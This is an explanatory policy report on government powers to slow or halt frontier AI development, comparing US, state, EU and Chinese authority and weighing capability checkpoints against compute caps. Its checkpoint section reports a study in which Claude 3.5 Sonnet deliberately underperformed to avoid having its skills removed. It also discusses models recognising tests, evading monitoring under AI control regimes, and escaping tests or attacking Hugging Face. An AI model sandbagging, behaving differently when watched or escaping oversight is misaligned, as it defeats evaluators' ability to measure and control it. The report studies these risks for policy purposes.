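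On 12 June 2026, days after launching Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received a US government directive to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), this included foreign nationals in the United States and on its own staff. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. It thought the order was a mistake but complied within hours. Wilful violations of export law carry up to 20 years in prison.

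The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that stop a model from helping with things like hacking. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026), citing CNN, names Amazon as the partner that found it. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, claimed that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method had turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. In a statement quoted in MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models*, it argued that applying the government's standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. Neither side published enough evidence for outsiders to judge these claims.

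The legal basis was weak. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June. Commerce relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but it cut off foreigners of every nationality and identified no military-intelligence use.

It is also unclear whether answering a prompt counts as an export. Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's country. But Fable's users receive only its answers, not its weights or source code. The bureau stated in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it had treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules.

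Commerce could reply that foreign companies can train their own models on the answers alone, a practice called distillation. The Harvard essay compares this with ordinary software. The regulations do not treat sharing the runnable version of a program as a deemed export, even though a skilled programmer can work backwards from it to something like the source code. Rozenshtein suggested a better argument for the government, which is that some answers might themselves be controlled technology if they contain what a person needs to build a hacking tool. That argument would justify controls on dangerous answers, but it would justify a ban on all answers only if Anthropic's filters could not separate out the dangerous ones, which was the fact in dispute.

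A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on releasing these and future models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Companies have few grounds for challenging such orders because Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the usual court review of agency action. They must argue that an order goes beyond the statute or violates the Constitution.

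The order stopped people from using the models, but it did not forbid Anthropic from training new ones. A control on model weights would come closer to restricting training because it would shut out employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents. Rozenshtein warned that these employees might include the researchers needed to fix the problem. Export law can obstruct AI development in the United States, but it gives Commerce no obvious way to prohibit American staff from training a model on American chips.

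It can also make voluntary arrangements harder to refuse. On 2 June Trump had signed the executive order that asks companies for early access to their models. The National Security Agency runs classified tests to decide which models qualify, according to SOFX's *Trump Signs AI Order Putting NSA at Center of Pre-Release Model Testing* (2026). Rosen and O'Brien, in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, confirm that the process is voluntary. Later that month, OpenAI restricted its rollout of GPT-5.6 after a government request, though it cautioned that this should not become normal practice. OpenAI had good reason to cooperate, because Anthropic had just lost its two best models overnight.

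### The November rule on rented chips

Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Chinese companies found they could rent time on the same chips in other countries, and data centres in Malaysia and its neighbours bought large numbers of them. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department released an interim rule against this practice, due to take effect on publication three days later.

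The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that the supplier knows will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. One Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, rates about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s.

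That is very little computing power for frontier training. If each H100 manages 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice, 760 of them perform about 3 × 10^17 and would take more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in several American laws. A Chinese company could stay below the limit at each of several data centres, but the rule adds together the computing power of data centres that work as a single system, as they would have to for one large training run.

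The rule also covers companies that never imported a chip. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule applies to anyone who possesses the hardware or is responsible for it, and that data centres run by American companies are not exempt. A centre that already provides a significant amount of computing power to these customers has 90 days to get a licence to continue. If a foreign data centre will not give enough information about its customers, the supplier is presumed to know of a violation. Commerce exempted systems used only to recommend products or content, provided the supplier reports them.

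Shipments of the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence whatever their purpose. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt from this requirement, subject to monthly reports.

WilmerHale doubts that existing law authorises everything in the rule. Commerce used to advise that its regulations did not cover the service of providing computing power. It also lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to remote access, suggesting that it thought it needed a new law. The House passed the bill in January, but it has not become law. Commerce now claims that a rule from October 2023 prohibited these rentals all along. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks this claim because the 2023 rule never expressly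 mentioned rented computing power and companies had built an industry on the assumption that renting was legal.

If the courts uphold the rule, Commerce will be able to slow development in China by restricting its supply of computing power, without slowing American companies. Commerce can also speed up development in China by approving chip sales. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 11 May it had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for the internet company Tencent. None had been shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted shipments of its H200 chip to China.

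Some members of Congress want to remove this discretion. The revised AI OVERWATCH Act would put the most advanced chips permanently off limits to China, whether Chinese customers wanted to buy them or use them remotely. At the start of December, lawmakers were trying to attach it and similar bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Speaker Johnson and House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries supported adding chip restrictions, but the final text was not settled.

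### Government purchasing

The government can also refuse to buy a company's products. In early 2026 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to let the models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. On 3 March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk under a 2018 law on government purchasing. The department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in work for the department.

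Anthropic sued over this decision and over a parallel one under another statute. In August, a federal court in California set aside the parallel decision because that statute required sabotage or subversion by an adversary. But on 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the exclusion under the 2018 law, two to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the 2018 law covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product. The majority held that Anthropic manipulated its product by training Claude to refuse certain tasks, whatever its motives.

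The ruling applies only to Defense Department work, so Anthropic can still train models and sell them to anyone else (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The exclusion cost the company a $200 million contract, which is small compared with what it raised on the stock market. The larger effect may be on other developers, who now know that they can lose government business because of the limits they train into a model. The government could just as easily use its purchasing power to reward caution, by buying only from companies that pass an independent audit.

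### Consumer law and emergency powers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. It can investigate a company and issue an order after a hearing, or ask a court for an injunction. In 2021 Everalbum, a photo-storage company, settled a case by agreeing to delete face-recognition models that it had built from customers' photos without proper consent. In 2023 the FTC barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years. The agency can make a company destroy a model, but only after showing or alleging that the company broke the law, and training a dangerous model is not in itself deceptive.

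The president has further powers in an emergency, though none is suited to halting training. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets him block transactions in which foreigners have an interest, once he declares an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. According to the Harvard essay, the act exempts "informational materials", a category that might include a model's answers. A president could perhaps argue that a developer's foreign investors have an interest in its training runs, but no court has considered this.

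The Defense Production Act is mainly for getting companies to make things the country needs. President Biden used it in a 2023 executive order that required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. A president who told every American developer to stop training would face the objection that Congress had not authorized the order. The Supreme Court ruled against President Truman on that ground in 1952, after he seized the country's steel mills during the Korean War.

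### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Trump has preferred a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026 he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI (SpaceXAI). The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the one-page text, in which each company promised to:

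- monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment, including whether they break into other systems;
- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work;
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check them as well;
- appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and make sure that problems are fixed.

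The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The monitoring promise covers training, so it would apply to a test like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack. But the Accord does not name a capability at which a company must stop, and it contains no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The Accord says it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law later.

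The first dates came on 3 December, when administration officials met the six companies. The White House statement, reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), gave these deadlines:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for controls that monitor alignment and keep models from accessing systems unexpectedly |
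| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for these controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

A company could meet all of these modest commitments without delaying a model. Anthropic already had outside evaluators. The Accord may still have some legal effect, because the FTC can treat a broken public promise as deceptive if it misleads customers about something that matters to them. Whether the agency would use the Accord that way depends partly on its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, who also helps lead the president's AI task force.

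Trump announced that task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October, with the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge. It coordinates federal AI policy and deals with companies and the public. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* describes a reported charter under which the task force is to study risks to finance, energy, water and other systems, and consider whether AI companies should be legally required to report hacking and attempts to get round safeguards. Under the charter, it must also examine the consequences of too much regulation.

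The Force has 120 days to report to Trump, which makes the deadline 1 February 2027 if the period began with the announcement, or possibly later if it began with the charter. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* found nothing in the October documents that gave the Force a role in enforcing the Accord. Its members include Hegseth and Ferguson, who have powers of their own, but the Force can only recommend that those powers be used. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected that Congress had not authorised the Force and that it therefore might not last.

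### What Congress could do

The Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce among the states and with foreign countries. Frontier developers buy chips from abroad and sell their models nationwide, so a law on training would very probably fall within that power. Congress could cap training compute, require a licence for each large run or ban a kind of research. Companies would probably challenge such laws under the First Amendment, since courts have treated some computer code as speech. But a limit on the scale or danger of training would be easier to defend than one on what a model may discuss.

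Several pending bills would use this power. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes Sanders and Casar's bill, which would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists to protect the public. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to shut down their systems, and would let the secretary of homeland security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents.

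The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, has support from both parties. Trahan wrote it with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Crowell & Moring counted 11 co-sponsors. It would require safety assessments, independent audits and incident reports, and would let the secretary of commerce suspend a frontier developer's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk".

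This emergency power would fill the largest gap in existing law, because it covers models a company is still training or using only internally. It might not have stopped the Hugging Face attack, because the damage was too small to count easily as a catastrophe and OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until the agents had finished. The power would be more useful against a danger the company had already reported, such as a model that keeps escaping from its tests.

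The bill would also give this power to the Commerce Department, which sent Anthropic the June letter. Amodei had asked for a government power to block dangerous models, but with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". The bill would at least require the secretary to find an imminent catastrophic risk, which Commerce did not have to do in June, and a court could examine that finding.

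Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress on 3 November, taking at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. In an exit poll cited by Crowell & Moring, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. When the new members take office on 3 January 2027, every unfinished bill will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

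Even with these large majorities, Democrats cannot make law alone. They would need four Republican votes to reach the 60 required for most bills in the Senate. To override a Trump veto, they would need two thirds of each chamber, including 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Trump has opposed federal AI regulation, though he might accept a provision in a defence or spending bill that he wanted for other reasons.

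Democrats can open investigations without his consent. From January, their committee chairs will be able to demand documents and testimony from AI companies and the Commerce Department, and Lau and colleagues report that many have promised to do so. Investigations can uncover facts that companies have kept from regulators, but they cannot slow a training run.

### Why an executive order cannot void a state law

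States have their own general power to protect residents, and they do not need permission from Congress to regulate AI. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, the Constitution, treaties and laws passed by Congress displace state law, which lawyers call *preemption*. An executive order is an instruction from the president to the people who work for him, and the clause does not cover it.

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025 to discourage state AI laws. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states. It told the Commerce Department to list burdensome state laws and withhold some broadband funding from the states that have them. It also told the FTC and the Federal Communications Commission to look for ways existing federal law might override state rules. Each of these steps depends on authority from outside the order. An agency can preempt state law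 only within the authority Congress gave it, and a lawsuit succeeds only if a judge finds that the state law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution.

The task force could argue that a state law burdens trade between states too heavily. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, even though most of the affected farms were in other states. California's AI law treats in-state and out-of-state developers alike, so it has a good chance of surviving the same challenge.

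The administration has also asked Congress to preempt state AI laws without creating a new regulator. The order cannot preempt those laws itself. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists the proposal under *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). Congress had not enacted it.

In an earlier attempt, the House passed a budget bill in May 2025 that would have banned states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senators tried to save the ban by tying it to broadband money and then by shortening it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it. Opposition to the ban was weaker than the vote suggests, because Ted Cruz, its main sponsor, also voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. A House draft called the Great American AI Act later revived the plan as a three-year freeze, and 203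 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against it.

A freeze on state AI laws that sets no federal rules may also be unconstitutional. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), a case about sports betting, the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot order states not to pass laws. To preempt state laws, Congress has to regulate private people or companies, by imposing duties on them or giving them rights. A statute that set safety duties for AI developers and displaced state duties on the same subject would meet that test much more easily.

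Section 9(b) of the original FRONTIER Act bill would bar states from imposing their own risk transparency, audit and incident reporting duties on frontier developers, except for rules that protect children, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). This is *ceiling preemption*, under which states can't go further than the federal law. On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revised version with *floor preemption*, which would displace only weaker state laws.

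California gives companies 15 days to report a serious incident, and New York gives them 72 hours. If the federal law set a seven-day limit as a ceiling, that limit would apply in both states. If it were a floor, it would replace California's limit, but New York could keep its stricter rule. A floor lets states respond to new dangers while Congress is deadlocked. But it also leaves companies with differing rules, and lawyers would argue about which law is stricter when each is tougher on a different point.

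Trahan's revision would also require disclosures and audits for recursive self-improvement. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not accepted the changes. If he withdraws, the bill loses some of the Republican support it would need in the Senate.

### What state officials can do

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mostly require developers to disclose information. Under SB 53, a large developer that fails to publish a safety framework, breaks its own framework or hides a serious incident can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state attorney general can bring a case. From January 2027, New York's attorney general will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in New York's financial regulator will oversee the companies.

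Neither law lets an official stop a training run or block a release. New York's legislature voted to forbid the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but amendments agreed with the governor removed that ban. The vetoed California bill, SB 1047, would have let the attorney general ask a court for an injunction. The remaining penalties are small for these companies. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue earns $1 million about every ten minutes. Fear of a public lawsuit, or of giving evidence to people suing for damages, probably influences such a developer more.

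States can ban a particular use of AI more easily than they can stop its development. An Illinois law of August 2025 forbids anyone to provide therapy through AI, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. A company that sells a therapy chatbot in Illinois cannot avoid the law by moving, because its customers are still there. But a frontier developer could avoid one state's ban on training by using a data centre in another.

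The White House can also oppose a state bill before it becomes law. Utah's HB 286, sponsored by Republican representative Doug Fiefia, would have required frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, much as California does. A House committee approved it without dissent. On 12 February 2026, the White House wrote to the Republican majority leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill then died in the Senate.

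The order of events suggests that the letter mattered, although bills also fail for many local reasons and no recorded vote shows whether it did. The letter had no legal force and could work only through Republican legislators who did not want to oppose their own president. Such influence has limits, since Republican voters chose Fiefia over a sitting state senator in June by 69.5% to 30.5%. Democrats will also hold 30 of the 50 governorships after November's elections, and those governors have less reason to listen.

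### The European Union

The European Commission has broader powers over released models. The AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. The Commission can demand documents from these companies. If the documents are not enough to show compliance, it can evaluate the model or have independent experts do so, with access to the source code if necessary. It can also order an evaluation to investigate a systemic risk, especially after a warning from its scientific panel.

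If the Commission finds that a model poses a serious risk, it can require the company to reduce that risk. It can also restrict the model's sale in the EU, or have the model withdrawn or recalled. A company that disobeys, or refuses access for an evaluation, faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €50 billion in turnover, the maximum is €1.5 billion.

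A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing 10^25 operations in training a model, or of learning that it will, so the Commission may learn of a large model before training ends. But the Act gives the Commission no express power to forbid the training. An American developer could finish the model, use it for its own research in California and keep it off the European market.

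The Commission has had these enforcement powers only since August, and it does not appear to have fined a frontier developer or ordered a model off the market under them. National authorities have used other laws. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI shut off ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after changing its privacy notices and controls. ChatGPT stayed available in other countries, and the order did not stop OpenAI from working on its next model.

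### China

China requires many AI services to get approval before release. Under its 2023 measures, a company offering the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, this covers most general chatbots. The company tests its own model and files the results with the regulator's provincial office. Officials then run further tests before the national office approves the registration.

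A 2024 technical standard illustrates these tests. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90% of the model's answers in a sample must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer. The first risk on the standard's list is content that violates "core socialist values". A model that is very good at breaking into computers could still pass.

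The regulator has used this power routinely, registering 346 generative AI services by the end of March 2025. It can also order a company to suspend a service that breaks the rules. The measures do not cover internal models, so registration delays release but not training.

Chinese officials can also influence development without publishing a rule. In September 2025 the regulator reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. It wanted them to use Chinese chips, but an instruction like this could also slow training. Companies in China have little chance of challenging an order in court, so the country's leaders could probably stop a training run faster than any Western government. They have shown no sign of wanting to halt frontier development at home.

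### Comparison of powers

The table covers powers in law in early December 2026 and leaves out pending bills.

| Authority | Halt training | Block release or use | Punish afterwards | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Able to halt training** | | | | |
| US Congress | Yes, by passing a law | Yes, by passing a law | Yes, by setting penalties | No law limiting frontier training |
| Chinese government | Probably, by direct order | Yes, by refusing registration | Yes | Registers services before release; no known halt to training |
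| **Able to block release or use** | | | | |
| US Commerce Department | No clear power at home; can restrict chips for Chinese developers | Yes for foreign users, though the legal basis is disputed | Yes, under export law | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026; chip rule in November |
| European Commission | No | Yes, within the EU | Fines of up to 3% of turnover | No apparent order or fine against a frontier developer |
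| US Defense Department | No | Only in its own and its contractors' work | Loss of contracts | Excluded Anthropic; upheld in September 2026 |
| **Mainly able to punish afterwards** | | | | |
| FTC | Only as a remedy for a violation | Only as a remedy for a violation | Yes | Made Everalbum delete models in 2021 |
| California attorney general | No | No, under SB 53 | Up to $1 million per violation | SB 53 in force since January 2026 |
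| New York attorney general | No | No, under the RAISE Act | Up to $3 million for repeat violations | Powers begin in January 2027 |

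## How a binding limit would work, and whether rival countries could agree on one

A law that limited the pace of AI would have to specify what officials measure and when a developer must stop. Most proposals use one of two designs. A *capability checkpoint* stops further development once a model reaches a stated dangerous ability, until its developer shows the model is safe. A *compute cap* limits the computing power anyone may use to train a model, regardless of what the model can do.

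### Capability checkpoints

A checkpoint is a stricter kind of capability-based rule. The regulator chooses tests for the abilities that worry it, such as taking control of a company's network without help, and the developer, or preferably an outside evaluator, runs them at intervals during training. If a model passes any of these tests, the developer has to stop making it more capable but can keep selling its older models and studying the new one. The developer can resume once it convinces the regulator that it can keep the model under control.

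Rodriguez likes this design because it delays a company only until the safety problem is solved. Finding a fix might take three years, but a company that already has good evidence would lose almost no time.

The trigger has to be lower than the dangerous level, because a model keeps improving between tests. If the relevant ability doubles every four months and evaluators test every two months, a model can become 2^0.5, or about 1.4, times as capable between tests, so the trigger should be no higher than about 70% of the dangerous level.

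Someone also has to decide what that level is. Rodriguez asks whether breaking into a single company's network should be enough, or only something like taking down a power grid. Anthropic's AI safety levels offer a rough answer, modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use to decide how carefully to handle a germ. But each developer now chooses its own thresholds, grades its own models and can change the thresholds when it likes. A legal checkpoint would give those decisions to a regulator or an independent auditor.

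A harder problem is that some models can recognise tests. This matters when evaluators look for a dangerous ability and when they later look for evidence of safety. Meinke and colleagues at the AI evaluation group Apollo Research demonstrated the first case in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024). They gave models multiplication problems and a document warning that developers would remove the arithmetic skills of any model that scored above 50%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which could get 99% of the problems right, got only 34% right after reading the warning. A model that underperformed like this on a hacking test would not trigger the checkpoint.

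OpenAI's Astra recognised about half of its tests as tests. If recognition were random, evaluators could correct for it. For example, a model that misbehaves 2% of the time when it doesn't recognise a test, and never when it does, would misbehave in 1% of all tests, so evaluators could double the measured rate. They cannot make this correction if the model mostly recognises the tests that offer a chance to do serious harm, which are the tests whose results matter most.

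Redwood Research has developed an approach it calls AI control, which reduces this dependence on the model's honesty. Evaluators assume the model is hostile and test whether it can get past the monitoring and isolation around it. A developer could use the results to justify ending a stop without proving that the model means well. The approach will become less reliable as models get better at finding escape routes the evaluators did not think of.

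A checkpoint also comes late, because a model that fails it already exists. Someone could steal the model's weights, or the model could try to escape. Rodriguez reports that some experts therefore want a limit that applies well before anyone builds a plausibly dangerous model.

### Compute caps

A compute cap applies before training starts. The developer submits a plan, and the regulator calculates how many operations the run would take. For a standard language model, this is about 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with one trillion weights and 17 trillion tokens needs about 10^26 operations. A cluster of 30,000 H100 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 operations a second, would take about 96 days.

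A company may not start a training run if its plan exceeds the cap. Nobody has to test the model, so a model cannot evade the rule by hiding its abilities. The restriction ends when the cap rises, either on a schedule written into the law or because the regulator decides that safety research has caught up. Companies would know years ahead how large a run they could start, which they could not know under a checkpoint.

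A cap on computing power is crude because it would forbid a harmless huge model and permit a small one trained on dangerous biological data. Developers could also split a large run into several legal ones, each starting from the weights produced by the last. The regulator would have to add up all the computing power used for a model and the earlier models it was built from, and decide whether to count the power a larger model used to write the training data.

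### How quickly better algorithms weaken a cap

Even a perfectly enforced cap on computing power becomes less effective as researchers find ways to train models with less of it. Rodriguez cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, which in early 2025 released a model that rivalled the best American ones despite reportedly using a fraction of the computing power.

Suppose algorithms become *A* times more efficient each year. After *t* years under a fixed cap, the largest legal run achieves what would have taken *A*^*t* times as much computing power at the start. Researchers call this adjusted amount *effective* training compute. Over two years, it grows 9-fold if *A* = 3 and 36-fold if *A* = 6.

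Nobody knows *A* precisely. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated a halving time of eight months, which makes *A* equal to 2^(12/8), or about 2.8. Their range gives values from 1.8 to 5.3. Amodei guessed about 4 in his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025).

| Efficiency gain per year (*A*) | Effective compute after 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 (slow end of Ho and colleagues' range) | 3.3 times | 20 times |
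| 2.8 (their central estimate) | 8 times | 180 times |
| 3 | 9 times | 240 times |
| 4 (Amodei's guess) | 16 times | 1,000 times |
| 5.3 (fast end of Ho and colleagues' range) | 28 times | 4,100 times |
| 6 | 36 times | 7,800 times |

A legislature that fixed a five-year schedule today would be guessing between a 20-fold increase and one of several thousand.

*A* may not have a single value. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tested individual improvements and found that much of the gain since 2012 appears only in large training runs. Most of it came from switching to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If that pattern continues, a cap that keeps runs small would also slow the gains in efficiency. AI that does research could have the opposite effect. If it made researchers 1.9 times as fast, the speed-up METR estimated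 for Anthropic's models, *A* would rise from 3 to 3^1.9, or about 8. This is only an illustration, because METR measured capability, not efficiency.

A fixed cap would still slow the frontier a great deal. Epoch AI has estimated that the compute used for frontier training grew fourfold to fivefold a year. At the lower rate and with *A* = 3, effective compute grows 12-fold a year without a cap. Over two years, it grows 144-fold without a cap and 9-fold with a fixed one.

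To stop effective compute from growing, the regulator would have to divide the cap by *A* every year. With *A* = 3, a cap of 10^26 would fall to about 10^25 after two years and 4 × 10^23 after five, low enough to restrict many small companies and universities. A slowly rising cap can still permit very fast progress. If the cap rose by half each year, effective compute could grow by a factor of (1.5 × 3)², or about 20, in two years.

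### Computing power used while a model runs

A cap on training would miss capability gains that come from using more computation when a model runs. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (2024), Snell and colleagues let a small model spend more computation on each maths problem, for instance by making many attempts and checking them. On problems it could already solve some of the time, it could beat a model 14 times larger with the same total computation. The extra computation helped much less on the hardest problems.

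It would also let developers run as many copies of a model as they liked. A company with 100,000 chips, whose model needs eight chips per copy, could run 12,500 copies day and night, compared with the about 700 agents that took part in the attack on Hugging Face. If the company's copies did AI research, they would raise *A* and weaken the cap further.

A regulator could limit the chips that a company uses to train and run models for its own AI research. That would address the feedback more directly than a training cap, but inspectors would have to distinguish research from ordinary work for customers, often on the same machines. A checkpoint has one advantage here, because evaluators can test a model with as much running time and as many copies as its developer would give it. A law could combine a cap to slow development with checkpoints to identify dangerous models that fall below the cap.

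### How inspectors could check compliance

A domestic regulator can check compliance by demanding records and sending inspectors. Rival countries have more difficulty checking each other, because each wants proof that the other is obeying the limit but does not want foreign inspectors to learn its secrets.

Chip records are the easiest place to start. Few factories can make the most advanced AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of these chips. Governments could register each chip's serial number, owner and location, and inspectors could ask to see some at random. Suppose a country has diverted 1% of its registered chips to a secret data centre. If inspectors ask to see 300 chips chosen at random, the chance that all of them are where they should be is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so inspectors would discover the diversion about 95% of the time.

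This works only for registered chips. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a "paucity" of Chinese orders for Nvidia's H200 while China builds up its own chip industry, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If that continues, a register based on American exports would cover a shrinking share of China's computing power. Inspectors would also need access to Chinese chip factories.

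Finding the chips does not reveal what they are doing. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed that chips occasionally record a digital fingerprint of the weights they are working on. The developer would later give inspectors an account of the training run, which the inspectors could check by repeating small parts of the run and comparing fingerprints. The fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the model, but the inspectors would need a secure place to repeat those parts.

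Electricity use can help outsiders detect large computing sites. An H100 uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, so 30,000 of them use about 42 megawatts, as much as a small town. Grid records and satellite images of cooling equipment would make a site of that size hard to hide, but they would not show whether it was training a model or answering customers' questions. An agreement could therefore limit the connections between groups of chips to a speed that is fast enough for running models but too slow for large-scale training, which requires chips to exchange data constantly.

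In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check compliance, from security features inside chips to protection for whistleblowers. They thought countries could eventually combine these into a reliable system, but warned that engineers had yet to build or properly test many of the technologies. A government that wanted an enforceable treaty in 2027 would have to rely mostly on inspectors, informants and spies.

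### Proposed treaties

The most detailed published proposal comes from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that has warned for many years that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. Existing AI services could continue.

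This cap is very low: Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, 20 times the proposed limit. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations, so an unmonitored cluster of that size could not complete an illegal training run quickly. But it would use only about 22 kilowatts, too little to show up in power records.

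The MIRI team knew that better algorithms would undermine the cap, so its agreement would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes violations harder to detect. Research is harder to inspect than chips because a new algorithm may begin as an idea on a whiteboard. This makes the ban the most intrusive part of the plan. Enforcing it could mean watching thousands of researchers and deciding which papers they may publish, and a government could abuse that power. Without the ban, though, a fixed cap fails at the rate in the table above.

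Other proposals ask for less or rely on different incentives:

- *A Narrow Path* (2024), by Miotti and colleagues, proposes preventing superintelligence for 20 years. An international commission would oversee the compute limits and could lower them as algorithms improved.
- Trager and colleagues, in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), would have an international body certify countries, not companies. Members would refuse to buy AI products from countries without a certificate or sell them the equipment to make AI. This gives outsiders a commercial reason to join, but it secures minimum standards, not a slower pace.
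- *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, expects deterrence instead of a treaty. A country that came close to dominating the others through AI would face sabotage of its data centres. Each government would still need to know how far its rivals had got, and a mistaken guess could start a war.

Alexandr Wang, one of those three authors, is now Meta's chief AI officer. On 22 November 2026, he wrote that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

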